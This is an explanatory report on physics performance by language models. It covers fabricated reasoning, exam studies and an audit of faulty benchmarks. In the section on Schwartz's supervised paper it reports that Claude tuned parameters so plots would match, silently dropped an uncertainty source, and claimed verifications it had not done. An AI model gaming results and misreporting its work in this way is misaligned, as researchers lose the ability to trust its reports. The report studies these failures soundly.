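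Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. They add that web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing. The rule also scores only the answer, so a right answer earns the full point even if the model invented a step or falsely claimed to have checked it.

### How Claude explained 36 + 59

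One part of Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was in the low nineties. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. This resembles the mixture of rough rules and repeating patterns that other researchers found in open models.

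When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The sum was right and that method works, but the researchers had found a different method inside the network.

The researchers attribute this to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, while training shaped how it does sums without giving it a description of that method. When asked about its method, it therefore gives the sort of answer a person would write. The finding is limited because the researchers traced the computation through a simplified replacement for parts of the network, and they said the technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

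Models use the steps they write before an answer, as their large gains in multiplication show. Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the sum, and the result does not mean that written working never affects answers.

### A physics paper written by Claude

Invented steps and false reports do more damage in long research work, where many later results can depend on one line. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, describes a case from December 2025. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, spent two weeks supervising Claude Opus 4.5 on a calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force.

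When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. Theory predicts how often each value should occur, but the standard approximations break down at a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder. The task was to derive a prediction that works there, compare it with simulations and write the paper.

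Schwartz chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself. When he asked for the whole paper in one prompt, every leading model failed. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 draw up a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude worked through it. Schwartz gave only text instructions and did not edit any files or paste in his own calculations.

After three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots that matched expectations. Some of its mistakes along the way were ordinary slips, such as missing factors of 2. But when Schwartz read the draft closely and questioned a term that looked wrong, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch.

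A later plot showed a smooth curve with a band showing the prediction's uncertainty. Schwartz had asked for a band that combined three standard sources of uncertainty. Claude left one out as too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. Someone who saw only the plot would have thought the band came from the standard calculation.

The written checks were no more reliable. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify that its formulas agreed with a known approximation, it repeatedly produced "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. It also said it had verified things it had not checked. In the derivation itself, it asserted that a certain kind of radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy. When Schwartz told it to start again from first principles, it found that the effect depends on the square of a momentum.

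The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Everything else in the paper depended on this formula. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, so Schwartz missed the error at first, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the source of the trouble. Claude fixed the formula after one short instruction in which Schwartz named the faulty part and told it to derive the replacement.

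To catch these problems, Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. They found many errors, and GPT solved one integral that Claude could not. But all three models missed some terms, and none could resolve a stray log(4π). He also told Claude to run checks that are standard in the field, such as whether the result reduces to a known one in a simpler limit. Claude had not identified these checks itself, but it ran each in about five minutes once he named it, and each exposed errors. Because Claude tended to stop after finding one mistake, he repeated the request until it found no more. Written instructions to show each calculation or say "I don't know" helped only a little.

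The paper came out on 5 January 2026. Schwartz considers it a valuable contribution, with a new factorization theorem and predictions that experiments can test. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. With Claude it took two weeks, including 50 to 60 hours of his own time. These are one physicist's estimates for one project, but even the lowest implies a saving of more than two months.

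They also depend on his expertise. Someone who could not have done the calculation would have had little reason to doubt the three-day draft. Schwartz says he would have had to check a new student's work just as closely, but that no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect.

### How often current models fabricate

Tests of factual recall give the clearest recent figures, though they do not measure invented steps or false reports. One such test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, was released in October 2026 and covers business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. It reports each model's accuracy and a net score, which rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and is unchanged by refusals. It also reports a "hallucination rate", a term that can be defined in quite different ways. Here it means the share of wrong answers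 among all replies that were not fully correct, including refusals and partial answers. Artificial Analysis does not state on its results page whether models could search the web.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The gap between the two implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and refused or only partly answered another 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, so the same wrong answers give a rate of roughly 57% (12 out of 21).

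Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of only 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all the questions. It gave fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, but also fewer correct ones. A model can have a low rate simply because it often refuses to answer. LFM3-1.7B had the next-lowest rate, 8%, and is so small that it probably can't answer many of the questions correctly.

Newer versions do not always fabricate less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's test results and risks, compares it with Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, which a model must answer without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score was slightly lower. Under pressure, it also followed instructions to assert something false more often than other recent Claude models did when it judged the harm to be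 low.

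## How models have scored on university physics examinations

Schwartz caught Claude's false checks because he could have done the calculation himself. University examiners can likewise catch errors in shorter problems because they know the answer to every question. Their mark schemes give credit for separate steps, so a marked script can show where a solution went wrong.

### The stages of a solution

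A solution usually has five stages: understanding the situation, choosing a principle, setting up equations, calculating, and checking the units and extreme cases. A problem from *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (Kortemeyer, 2025) illustrates these stages. A 60 kg woman stands on a scale in a lift. The lift and scale have a combined mass of 815 kg. The lift accelerates upward from rest, and the tension in its cable is 9,410 N. The task is to find the scale's reading in newtons.

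The cable pulls everything, which has a total mass M of 875 kg, while the scale pushes only the woman, whose mass m is 60 kg. The principle is Newton's second law, which equates the net force on an object with its mass times its acceleration. We apply it once to everything on the cable and once to the woman:

T − Mg = Ma

N − mg = ma

Here T is the tension, N is the push of the scale on the woman, g is the strength of gravity and a is the acceleration. The first equation gives g + a = T/M, and the second gives N = m(g + a), so

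N = (m/M) × T = (60/875) × 9,410 = 645 N

The ratio m/M has no unit, so the answer is in newtons, as it should be. If the cable snapped, T would be zero, and the formula correctly gives a reading of zero for a lift in free fall. The reading is also higher than the woman's normal weight of 588 N, which makes sense because she feels heavier as the lift speeds up.

An error is possible at each stage:

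| Stage | Typical error | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the situation | Takes 815 kg as the total mass | 693 N |
| Choosing a principle | Ignores the acceleration and gives her normal weight | 588 N |
| Setting up equations | Gets a sign wrong and writes N = m(g − a) | 531 N |
| Calculating | Has the right formula but swaps two digits | 654 N |
| Checking | Accepts 531 N, though she should feel heavier | 531 N |

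The free-fall check reveals the wrong sign, because that version gives 1,176 N instead of zero for a falling lift, but it doesn't reveal the misread mass, because the formula still gives zero. So a solver who misreads the situation can do everything else correctly and find nothing wrong.

Gerd Kortemeyer, a physicist at ETH Zurich, gave this problem to GPT-5 Thinking and told it only to solve it and format the answer. The model worked in symbols, as above, and confirmed the result by calculating the acceleration separately. It also avoided two traps in later parts of the problem. On the Moon, with the same tension, the scale would still read 645 N because g cancels out of the formula. With a 12 kg toddler instead of the woman, the scale would read 137 N, not a fifth of 645 N, because the total mass changes too.

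### Three tests from early 2023

Earlier models scored much lower. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the coursework and a final exam from a first-year course he had taught at Michigan State University. ChatGPT got 14 of the 30 exam questions right, or 47%. With homework, lecture quizzes and programming included, its course total was 54.55%. That would have earned credit for the course, but with a grade below the average a student needs to graduate.

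Calculation was a major weakness for ChatGPT, which made numerical errors in 25 of 51 numerical homework problems. In one, it gave the angle whose tangent is 0.45/0.71 as 18.43° instead of about 32.4°. It did best in the programming component, where it outperformed every student in the course.

The exam's final answers also did not always reflect the quality of the reasoning. Five answers were wrong only because of arithmetic, and Kortemeyer would have given them substantial partial credit. Five others were right despite flawed reasoning and would not have earned full marks. Marking by hand would have changed the marks for a third of the questions, but the changes nearly cancel out, and he estimates that the total would have been between 46% and 50%.

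Kortemeyer thought at the time that AI would very probably remain unable to evaluate its own work. Two and a half years later, GPT-5 Thinking checked its work on the lift problem without being prompted.

West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Force Concept Inventory, 30 multiple-choice questions about motion and forces that test concepts more than calculation. GPT-3.5 got 15 right and GPT-4 got 28, a higher score than about 96% of students got at the end of an introductory course at a large American university. One of GPT-4's two wrong answers would have been right with air resistance, and GPT-4 answered that question correctly once West told it to neglect air resistance.

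In one question, a ball on a string is moving in a circle and is heading north when the string breaks. GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that the ball would continue along the tangent, but it gave the tangent's direction as east. Its final answer was that the ball would curve west. GPT-4 correctly answered that the ball would continue north.

GPT-4's answers hardly changed when West altered irrelevant words in the questions, but GPT-4 did worse when a question did not sound like a physics problem. West described a toddler's toy truck that landed farther from a table than a toy car, and asked whether the truck's bulk was the reason. GPT-4 suggested that the truck went farther because it was heavier and so had more momentum. But mass does not affect how far a toy flies if we ignore air resistance, so the truck must have left the table faster. West tried only three informal questions, and notes that other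 people got better answers with different wording.

In a third, harder test, Aaronson gave GPT-4 the 2019 final exam from his advanced undergraduate course in quantum information at the University of Texas at Austin. He reports in *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!* that he and his teaching assistant, Justin Yirka, gave it 69 out of 100. The students had averaged 74.4, though many of the weaker ones had already dropped the course.

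GPT-4 got 17 of 20 true-or-false questions right and also did well on conceptual questions. It was weakest at calculation, where it often chose the right method but made mistakes carrying it out. In one question, it had to find a density matrix, a table of numbers that describes the state of one part of a quantum system. The numbers on the diagonal are probabilities and must add up to 1, but GPT-4's added up to 4/3.

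Yirka also missed the error, which a simple check would have exposed, and first gave this answer full marks. After readers of the blog pointed out the mistake, Aaronson reduced the mark to 1 out of 5, and the total fell from 73 to 69. GPT-4 got full credit for a true-or-false question on the Bell inequality, although its explanation was about an unrelated theorem, because only the final answer counted, as it would have for students.

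### A whole degree at Hull

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Pimbblet and Morrell gave GPT-4 the examinations and coursework of the University of Hull's three-year physics degree (*Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?*, 2024). They marked its work themselves, using the official criteria. GPT-4 would have averaged 65%, an upper second, which is the second-highest class of British degree.

GPT-4 still failed the degree, because students must pass the laboratory work and an oral examination on their final project. It could write risk assessments and analyse uncertainties but could not handle equipment, and its marks for laboratory skills ranged from 0% to 30%. Pimbblet and Morrell gave it zero for the oral examination. The 65% includes a zero for the whole final project but does not reflect the requirement to pass the laboratory work.

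The marks for the final written examinations show an odd pattern:

| Year of the degree | Examination marks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mechanics and optics 36%, electromagnetism 38%, quantum physics and matter 42%, astronomy 62% | 45% |
| Second | Waves and solids 60%, thermodynamics and relativity 61%, quantum mechanics 85%, stars 87% | 73% |
| Third | Quantum and plasma physics 58%, lasers 82%, matter at extremes 83%, galaxies and cosmology 86% | 77% |

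GPT-4 did worst in the first year, although students usually find later courses harder. The type of question is a likely reason. Pimbblet and Morrell found that GPT-4 was good at descriptive answers and one-step calculations, but poor at diagrams and problems with several steps. In the first-year quantum and matter paper, it got 25 of 30 marks for the quantum half and 5 of 30 for the other half. A low mark in mechanics therefore did not mean that GPT-4 lacked the knowledge for more advanced subjects, although it might mean that for a student.

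A model could also give a familiar answer instead of the correct one. Pimbblet and Morrell asked a version of ChatGPT older than GPT-4 for the acceleration due to gravity at the International Space Station, 420 km up. Its working was correct until the last line, where it gave 9.81 m/s², the value at the Earth's surface, instead of 8.64 m/s². When they asked it to show that the answer was 8.64, it did so easily.

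### The University College London study

In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Navaz and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) gave several generations of models the same questions, and human markers assessed the answers in detail. They started with 30 questions, ten each in classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. In each subject, two questions required explanations and eight required calculations.

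Each model answered every question three times, each time in a new conversation. The prompt included the number of marks available and instructions to act as a top physics student and work step by step. The markers gave full credit for any valid method, but no credit for a correct final value that a model had forced out of flawed steps.

In late 2024, GPT-4o scored 85.22% in mechanics and 85.12% in quantum mechanics, but only 55.68% in electromagnetism. In early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high scored 98.97%, 98.81% and 90.53%, respectively. For the newer models of late 2025, the researchers used only 18 of the 30 questions. They also recalculated the earlier scores for these 18, which allows a fair comparison:

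| Model | Tested | Mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | late 2024 | 83.0% | 87.0% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | early 2025 | 96.2% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| o3-mini-high | early 2025 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | late 2025 | 96.2% | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | late 2025 | 98.7% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | late 2025 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
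| DeepSeek-V3.2 | late 2025 | 100% | 97.7% | 96.6% |

Most of the improvement had happened by early 2025. After that, the models scored so close to full marks that the test could hardly distinguish them. The 18 questions include 49 marks for electromagnetism, and GPT-5.1 lost three of the 147 available over three attempts.

The few remaining errors were quite specific. In one question, a square loop of wire lies to the right of a long straight wire carrying current downward, and the loop moves away from the wire. The models had to calculate the induced voltage and give the direction of the current in the loop. The straight wire's magnetic field points out of the page at the loop and weakens as the loop moves away. The induced current opposes this weakening, so it flows anticlockwise.

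Nearly every model up to early 2025 did the calculation correctly but got the direction wrong on all three attempts, scoring 10 marks out of 11 each time. Random guesses would have been right half the time, so the models seem to have had a consistent bias. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that text is a poor way to represent directions in three dimensions, though they did not test this. By late 2025, the best models got the direction right on some attempts but not others.

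On a relativity question, early models made an error similar to the 9.81 at Hull. The question required the inverse Lorentz transformation, which converts a moving particle's measurements into those of an observer in the laboratory, but the models used the standard transformation, which goes the other way. The two differ only in the sign of the velocity. Donaldson and colleagues think the models chose the standard one because physics texts use it far more often. The equivalent mistake in the lift problem would be a wrong sign at the equation stage.

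Some lost marks had little to do with physics. In one electromagnetism question, models often did not state that light is an electromagnetic wave. The mark scheme gave credit for stating this, but an answer could easily have left it implicit.

### Diagrams

Six of UCL's original 30 questions had figures, but the text alone was enough to solve five of them. The exception was a question about finding the current through an ammeter in a circuit with several resistors. The four models from 2024 scored only 12% to 15% on it. They put resistors on the wrong branches, so their later calculations were for a different circuit. This question was worth 11 of the 88 marks for electromagnetism, so it can account for at most 12.5 of the 44 percentage points that GPT-4o lost in that subject.

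The 18 questions given to newer models did not include the circuit, so the high scores in the table provide almost no evidence of whether those models could read a diagram.

In a much larger test, described in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini attempt 1,203 problems five times each. The problems came from *Fundamentals of Physics*, a standard textbook by Halliday, Resnick and Walker. The model got 96% right when the problem was only text and 79% when it came with an image.

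GPT-5 marked the 6,015 final answers against the textbook's answer key. Bralin and Rebello checked 600 of its marks by hand and found 14 mistakes, far too few to explain a gap of 17 points. Comparing final answers is also easier for a model than marking the working. When Donaldson and colleagues had GPT-4o mark solutions using a mark scheme, its marks differed from human marks by an average of 19 percentage points. Gemini 3.0 Pro's marks differed by about 8 points.

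The problems with images were not the same problems as those without, so the images may not be the whole reason for the gap. The problems might simply have been harder. However, o4-mini got 84% right even on the problems that the textbook rates as hardest, which suggests that difficulty explains only part of it. The chapter on motion along a straight line, some of the simplest physics in the book, points the same way:

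| Chapter | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Motion along a straight line | 100% | 46% |
| Vectors | 98% | 48% |
| Waves, first chapter | 93% | 17% |
| Circuits | 100% | 88% |
| Gravitation | 99% | 100% |

The numbers for single chapters are rough, since the first chapter on waves has only seven problems with images. But Bralin and Rebello's results show how much a text-only test can miss. *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* (2025), which used the first volume of the same book, left out 221 of 629 problems because o3-mini could not process figures.

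Paul, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?*, give a better idea of what goes wrong. They used written questions from two Advanced Placement physics exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. The papers covered 2015 to 2025, except for 2020. Three physicists marked each answer with the official guidelines, and these are the average scores:

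| Model | Physics 1 (mainly mechanics) | Physics 2 (other topics) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.1 mini | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 91.2% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 91.7% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.7% | 92.0% |

Scores varied widely between exam papers. Claude scored 71.9% on the 2017 Physics 1 paper and 100% on the 2021 paper. Paul and colleagues found many of the errors in questions that depended on diagrams, graphs or directions. In one question, two blocks slide down frictionless ramps of the same height but different shapes. Several models answered that the blocks would reach the floor together, because they did not account for how a ramp's shape affects the time a block takes to slide down. In another, all four models misread the pressures and volumes on a graph and so gave the wrong direction for the flow of heat. The models also confused series and parallel connections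 in circuits and misapplied the right-hand rule, which gives the directions of magnetic fields and forces.

These were free or standard versions, and the strongest models of the same months did better. For a separate test in November and December 2025, Donaldson and colleagues wrote 15 new questions that nobody could solve without the diagram:

| Model | Mechanics | Quantum physics | Electromagnetism |
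|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

One of the new questions was based on the earlier circuit problem. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved it every time, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still made small mistakes about which parts were connected.

In one mechanics question, a horizontal force pushes a 25 kg box against a 40° slope, and the solver has to find the range of forces that keep the box still. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes took the force to act along the slope, as it does in many textbook problems. Even if the algebra is correct, this misreading changes the calculated maximum force from about 306 N to 195 N.

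Scores on questions about graphs have improved similarly, with some setbacks. Stone, Zhang and Utter (2026), in *AI is ready, but are the students?*, gave GPT-5 a 26-question test on graphs of motion, with 60 attempts at each question. GPT-5 averaged 84%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 in an earlier study, and answered 15 questions correctly on every attempt. On one question, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as possible answers.

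In Kortemeyer's 2025 tests, GPT-5 Thinking answered 27 of 30 questions correctly on a first-semester final exam and 25 of 30 on a second-semester one. The 2023 version of ChatGPT got 14 of 30 on a first-semester final, but without the multiple-choice options that GPT-5 Thinking had. Most of GPT-5 Thinking's errors involved circuit diagrams or problems that students were supposed to solve by tracing light rays with a ruler.

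Diagrams therefore still caused errors in late 2025, but far fewer for the best models. None of these studies tested the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

### Coaching and contamination

The scores also depend on how much help a model had and whether it could have seen the questions in training:

| Test | Help beyond the question | Could the model have seen the questions? |
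|---|---|---|
| Kortemeyer's 2023 course | Figures described in words, and hints on homework but not on the exam | Possibly |
| West | Figures described in words | Probably not |
| Aaronson | Circuits given as code | Almost certainly not |
| Pimbblet and Morrell | Extensive coaching | Unknown |
| Donaldson and colleagues | Instructions to work in steps | Possibly the original 30, but not the new diagram questions |
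| Bralin and Rebello | None | Probably, since the textbook is popular |
| Paul and colleagues | Detailed instructions on exam technique | Probably, since questions and mark schemes are public |

Coaching mattered most at Hull, where Pimbblet and Morrell tried to cheat as well as they could. They reworded questions, split them into parts, asked for longer answers and used plug-ins, but did not edit what GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 was more likely to get later steps right when they could get it to write out an early one. Splitting a problem into suitable parts is some of the work of setting it up, so the 65% score partly reflects the skill of two experienced lecturers. They acknowledge that a typical student would probably get less out of GPT-4.

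Hints helped much less in Kortemeyer's course. ChatGPT had up to five attempts at most homework problems, with advice between them, but it rarely corrected a wrong answer. It often apologised and then repeated the mistake.

Describing a figure in words also helps the model, because the description does much of the interpretation for it. West tried not to give answers away. For the ball on a string, he described the possible paths by compass direction, since the word "tangential" would have pointed to the right choice. He thought the descriptions might still have changed the difficulty of seven of the 30 questions.

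Evidence on whether models saw exam questions or answers in training is mostly indirect. Aaronson's exam is the least likely to have been in the training data, because as far as he could tell he had never put it online. West found that a large public collection of web text, a likely source of ChatGPT's training data, did not include the websites most likely to have answers to his test.

All four models scored below 80% on the Advanced Placement Physics 1 papers from 2017 and 2022, although the questions had been public for years. DeepSeek R1 scored 97.7% on the 2025 paper, which was the least likely to have been in its training data. Memorised mark schemes may have helped on some questions, but they can't explain this pattern.

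Contamination is also a poor explanation for the difference between text and images in the Halliday and Resnick problems. Both kinds of problem come from the same book and share an answer key, so a model that had memorised the key should have done well on both. Contamination might still have raised both scores (96% and 79%) somewhat. At UCL, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored at least 93% in every subject on the new diagram questions, so their high scores on the older set probably did not depend on having seen it.

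### What an examination leaves out

The zeros at Hull are weak evidence of what GPT-4 knew. It could not enter the laboratory, but it got 9 of 10 marks for a written task on laboratory safety. Pimbblet and Morrell assumed that GPT-4 would fail an oral examination and did not hold one, although they note that software could feed answers to a candidate during a remote interview.

Some tasks in the written tests were also changed to suit the models. When an Advanced Placement question required a graph, the model was prompted to describe it in words, so the markers could not see whether it could draw one. Even these descriptions often left out features such as the scale or the point of equilibrium.

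Examination questions are also short and, unlike research problems, usually give the solver all the necessary information. In December 2025, when the best models were close to full marks on UCL's questions, none of them produced Schwartz's paper from a single prompt. Claude's worst error in that project, the borrowed formula, resembles the early models' use of the standard Lorentz transformation in place of its inverse. A UCL marker could find the wrong transformation by looking at the mark scheme, but Schwartz had none to check Claude's formula against.

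## Physics benchmarks: errors by the model and errors by the marker

By late 2025 the best models scored close to full marks on University College London's physics questions, which people marked. Scores were much lower on physics benchmarks, which software marks. In early 2025 OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest score on UGPhysics, a set of more than 5,000 undergraduate problems, with 49.8%. Its o3-mini had the highest score on PHYSICS, another set of university-level problems, with 59.9%. TPBench, also from 2025, ranges from undergraduate exercises to research problems, and models failed most of the research problems. On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges that physicists wrote for the benchmark, GPT-5 scored 5.7% in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists wrote to test graduate-level knowledge.

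Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, finds such scores plausible at first sight, because the hardest part of physics is often deciding which calculation is worth doing. But he reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt. A score can stop rising either because the remaining questions are too hard or because the marker rejects right answers.

### The Yale audit

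To find out why answers were rejected, Sous and a team based mainly at Yale had physicists go through them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts each apparent failure into one of three categories. In a model error, the question and reference answer are sound, but the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the question and reference answer are also sound, but the marking program rejects a correct answer from the model. A benchmark error is a fault in the test itself, such as a wrong reference answer, contradictory conditions or a missing assumption that nobody could infer from the question.

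The audit covered six benchmarks, using only questions without images that have a definite final answer. On four of them GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 502 questions, and the original marking programs rejected its answers to 250. For Humanity's Last Exam and PHYBench, which includes Physics Olympiad problems, this means that up to five attempts all failed. For UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced problems, it means that a single attempt failed. Physics PhD students then reviewed the 250 rejections:

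| Question set | Questions | Rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections (4.8%) were model errors. Most of the problems on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics came from programs that compare answers by fixed rules, while most of those on Humanity's Last Exam came from the questions and their reference answers.

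Specialists checked questions from the other two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, whether or not the model had failed them, and repaired the faulty ones where they could. They found faults in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they reviewed and in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, the physics of how large numbers of particles behave together.

### A right answer marked wrong

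In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top centre to each lower one makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3) and whose sine is 1/√3. Three equal contact forces N hold up the top ball:

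3N × √(2/3) = P, so N = P/√6

Each contact also pushes a lower ball outward with a force of N/√3, or P/(3√2). The rope runs along two sides of the triangle at each ball, and its two pulls combine into an inward force of √3 × T. For the ball to stay still, these must be equal, so

T = P/(3√6)

On one PHYBench problem, GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives the reference answer. But PHYBench's program scores a formula by how closely its form matches the reference, and it gave the model zero.

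PRISM-Physics rejected an answer about a diver slowing down in water, although the answer agreed with the reference in every part. The reviewer noted, "The two responses are identical." The visible differences were trivial, such as bx/m in place of (b/m)x.

### Questions with no single right answer

A CritPt challenge concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum spins sit on a honeycomb pattern and interact with their neighbours. The question sets the strength of the interaction to 1 and asks for the lowest energy to three decimal places. It doesn't say whether the 1 multiplies Pauli matrices, written σ, or spin operators, written S. Physicists use both, and S = σ/2, so

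S × S = (σ × σ)/4

The energy is therefore four times as large under one convention as under the other. A model can do the physics correctly and still have to guess which number will be marked correct. The auditor fixed the question by writing out the energy formula with Pauli matrices.

Other questions had a plain mistake in the reference answer. One from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two pairs of stars, where θ is the angle an observer sees between the stars in a pair. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio can't be negative either, yet the reference answer was −√2. The setter had the right expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line. The model's answer, 2 − √2 (about 0.59), is correct.

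One UGPhysics question is whether a particle on a spring can ever return to its resting point sooner with light damping than with critical damping, the minimum needed to prevent overshoot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered yes, but the reference answer was no. The model's answer is right for the question as written, because a lightly damped particle can reach the resting point earlier and swing past it. Critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting.

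In CMT-Benchmark, the model had to judge whether the correlation between distant spins dies away in a chain of quantum spins in an external field. The field tilts all the spins the same way, so the ordinary correlation never vanishes. Only the "connected" correlation, which subtracts the effect of the shared tilt, does. The reference answer was based on the connected correlation, but the question didn't specify it, and the model used the ordinary one. After the auditors specified the connected correlation and corrected another part of the reference answer, the model's answer matched. Such a repair may make the question slightly easier, because it tells the solver something the original wording left open.

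### How the scores changed

The auditors dropped faulty questions from the first four sets, and kept the repaired versions in the other two. A language model then marked new runs of each set. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's mean@4 scores before and after, except that the earlier CritPt figure is a mean@5 from Artificial Analysis. The last two columns multiply each score by the number of questions, which gives the average number of answers accepted per run:

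| Question set | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after | Accepted answers before | Accepted answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 26.5 | 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 13.0 | 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 95.5 | 91.3 |
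| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30.5 | 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 22.6 | 47.3 |

After correction, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@4 scores were above 90% on every set, so it could solve nearly all of these problems at least sometimes. On CritPt, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 28.6% to 78.2%. The score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no tools, rose from 17.7% to 54.6%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B rose from 5.4% to 28.2%. The corrected CritPt is therefore still hard enough to distinguish between models.

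The scores rose for different reasons. On PRISM-Physics, the number of accepted answers rose from 13 to 70, even though there were fewer questions, because a better marker found many correct answers that the old one had missed. On Humanity's Last Exam, the number of accepted answers fell slightly, and the score rose only because 86 questions were removed. The 78.7% figure is right only if 43% of the text-only physics questions in this prominent, expert-written test are defective.

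### How far to trust the audit

Removing only questions that a model failed raises its score, whether or not those questions were faulty. In the first four sets, reviewers looked only at rejected answers. They didn't check the 252 accepted answers for errors the marker had missed, or for faulty questions on which the model happened to match the reference. The corrected scores on these sets may therefore be somewhat too high, and the scores before and after correction cover different sets of questions.

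Reviewers counted 12 model errors, but some of the other 238 answers may also have been wrong. They classed a case as a benchmark error whenever the question or reference answer was faulty, even if the model had also reasoned badly. Ansari and colleagues say that the model solved many of these questions correctly despite a wrong reference answer, but the count of 12 excludes any mistakes it made on the rest.

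Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases, and one person reviewed the other 54. The paired reviewers gave different labels to 56 cases, which a third reviewer then settled. In 34 of these, the choice was between a benchmark error and a grader error, so neither reviewer blamed the model. In the other 22, one of the two did. If we added all 22 to the 12 model errors, the total would be 34 of the 250 rejections, which is still only 14%. The preliminary review by an AI system is a bigger concern, because every reviewer saw it and it may have pushed them towards the same mistakes.

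CritPt avoids the one-sided selection, but its official reference answers are secret, so the auditors solved the problems themselves. Each problem had only one specialist, who could use AI tools. If the specialist and the model made the same mistake, nobody would notice.

The rise on CritPt is too large to come mainly from selecting or correcting questions. Before the auditors changed any wording, GPT-5.6 Sol already got 82.6% on the 56 challenges they reviewed. Even if it had failed all 14 challenges they did not review, its score on all 70 would be 66%, twice the reported 32.3%. The rest of the gap must come from the reference answers, the marking or the conditions of the two tests, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without the official answers. Ansari and colleagues also describe a separate audit in which Anthropic obtained corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements,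 after which Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4%. Anthropic has an interest in a high score, but two separate teams got similar results.

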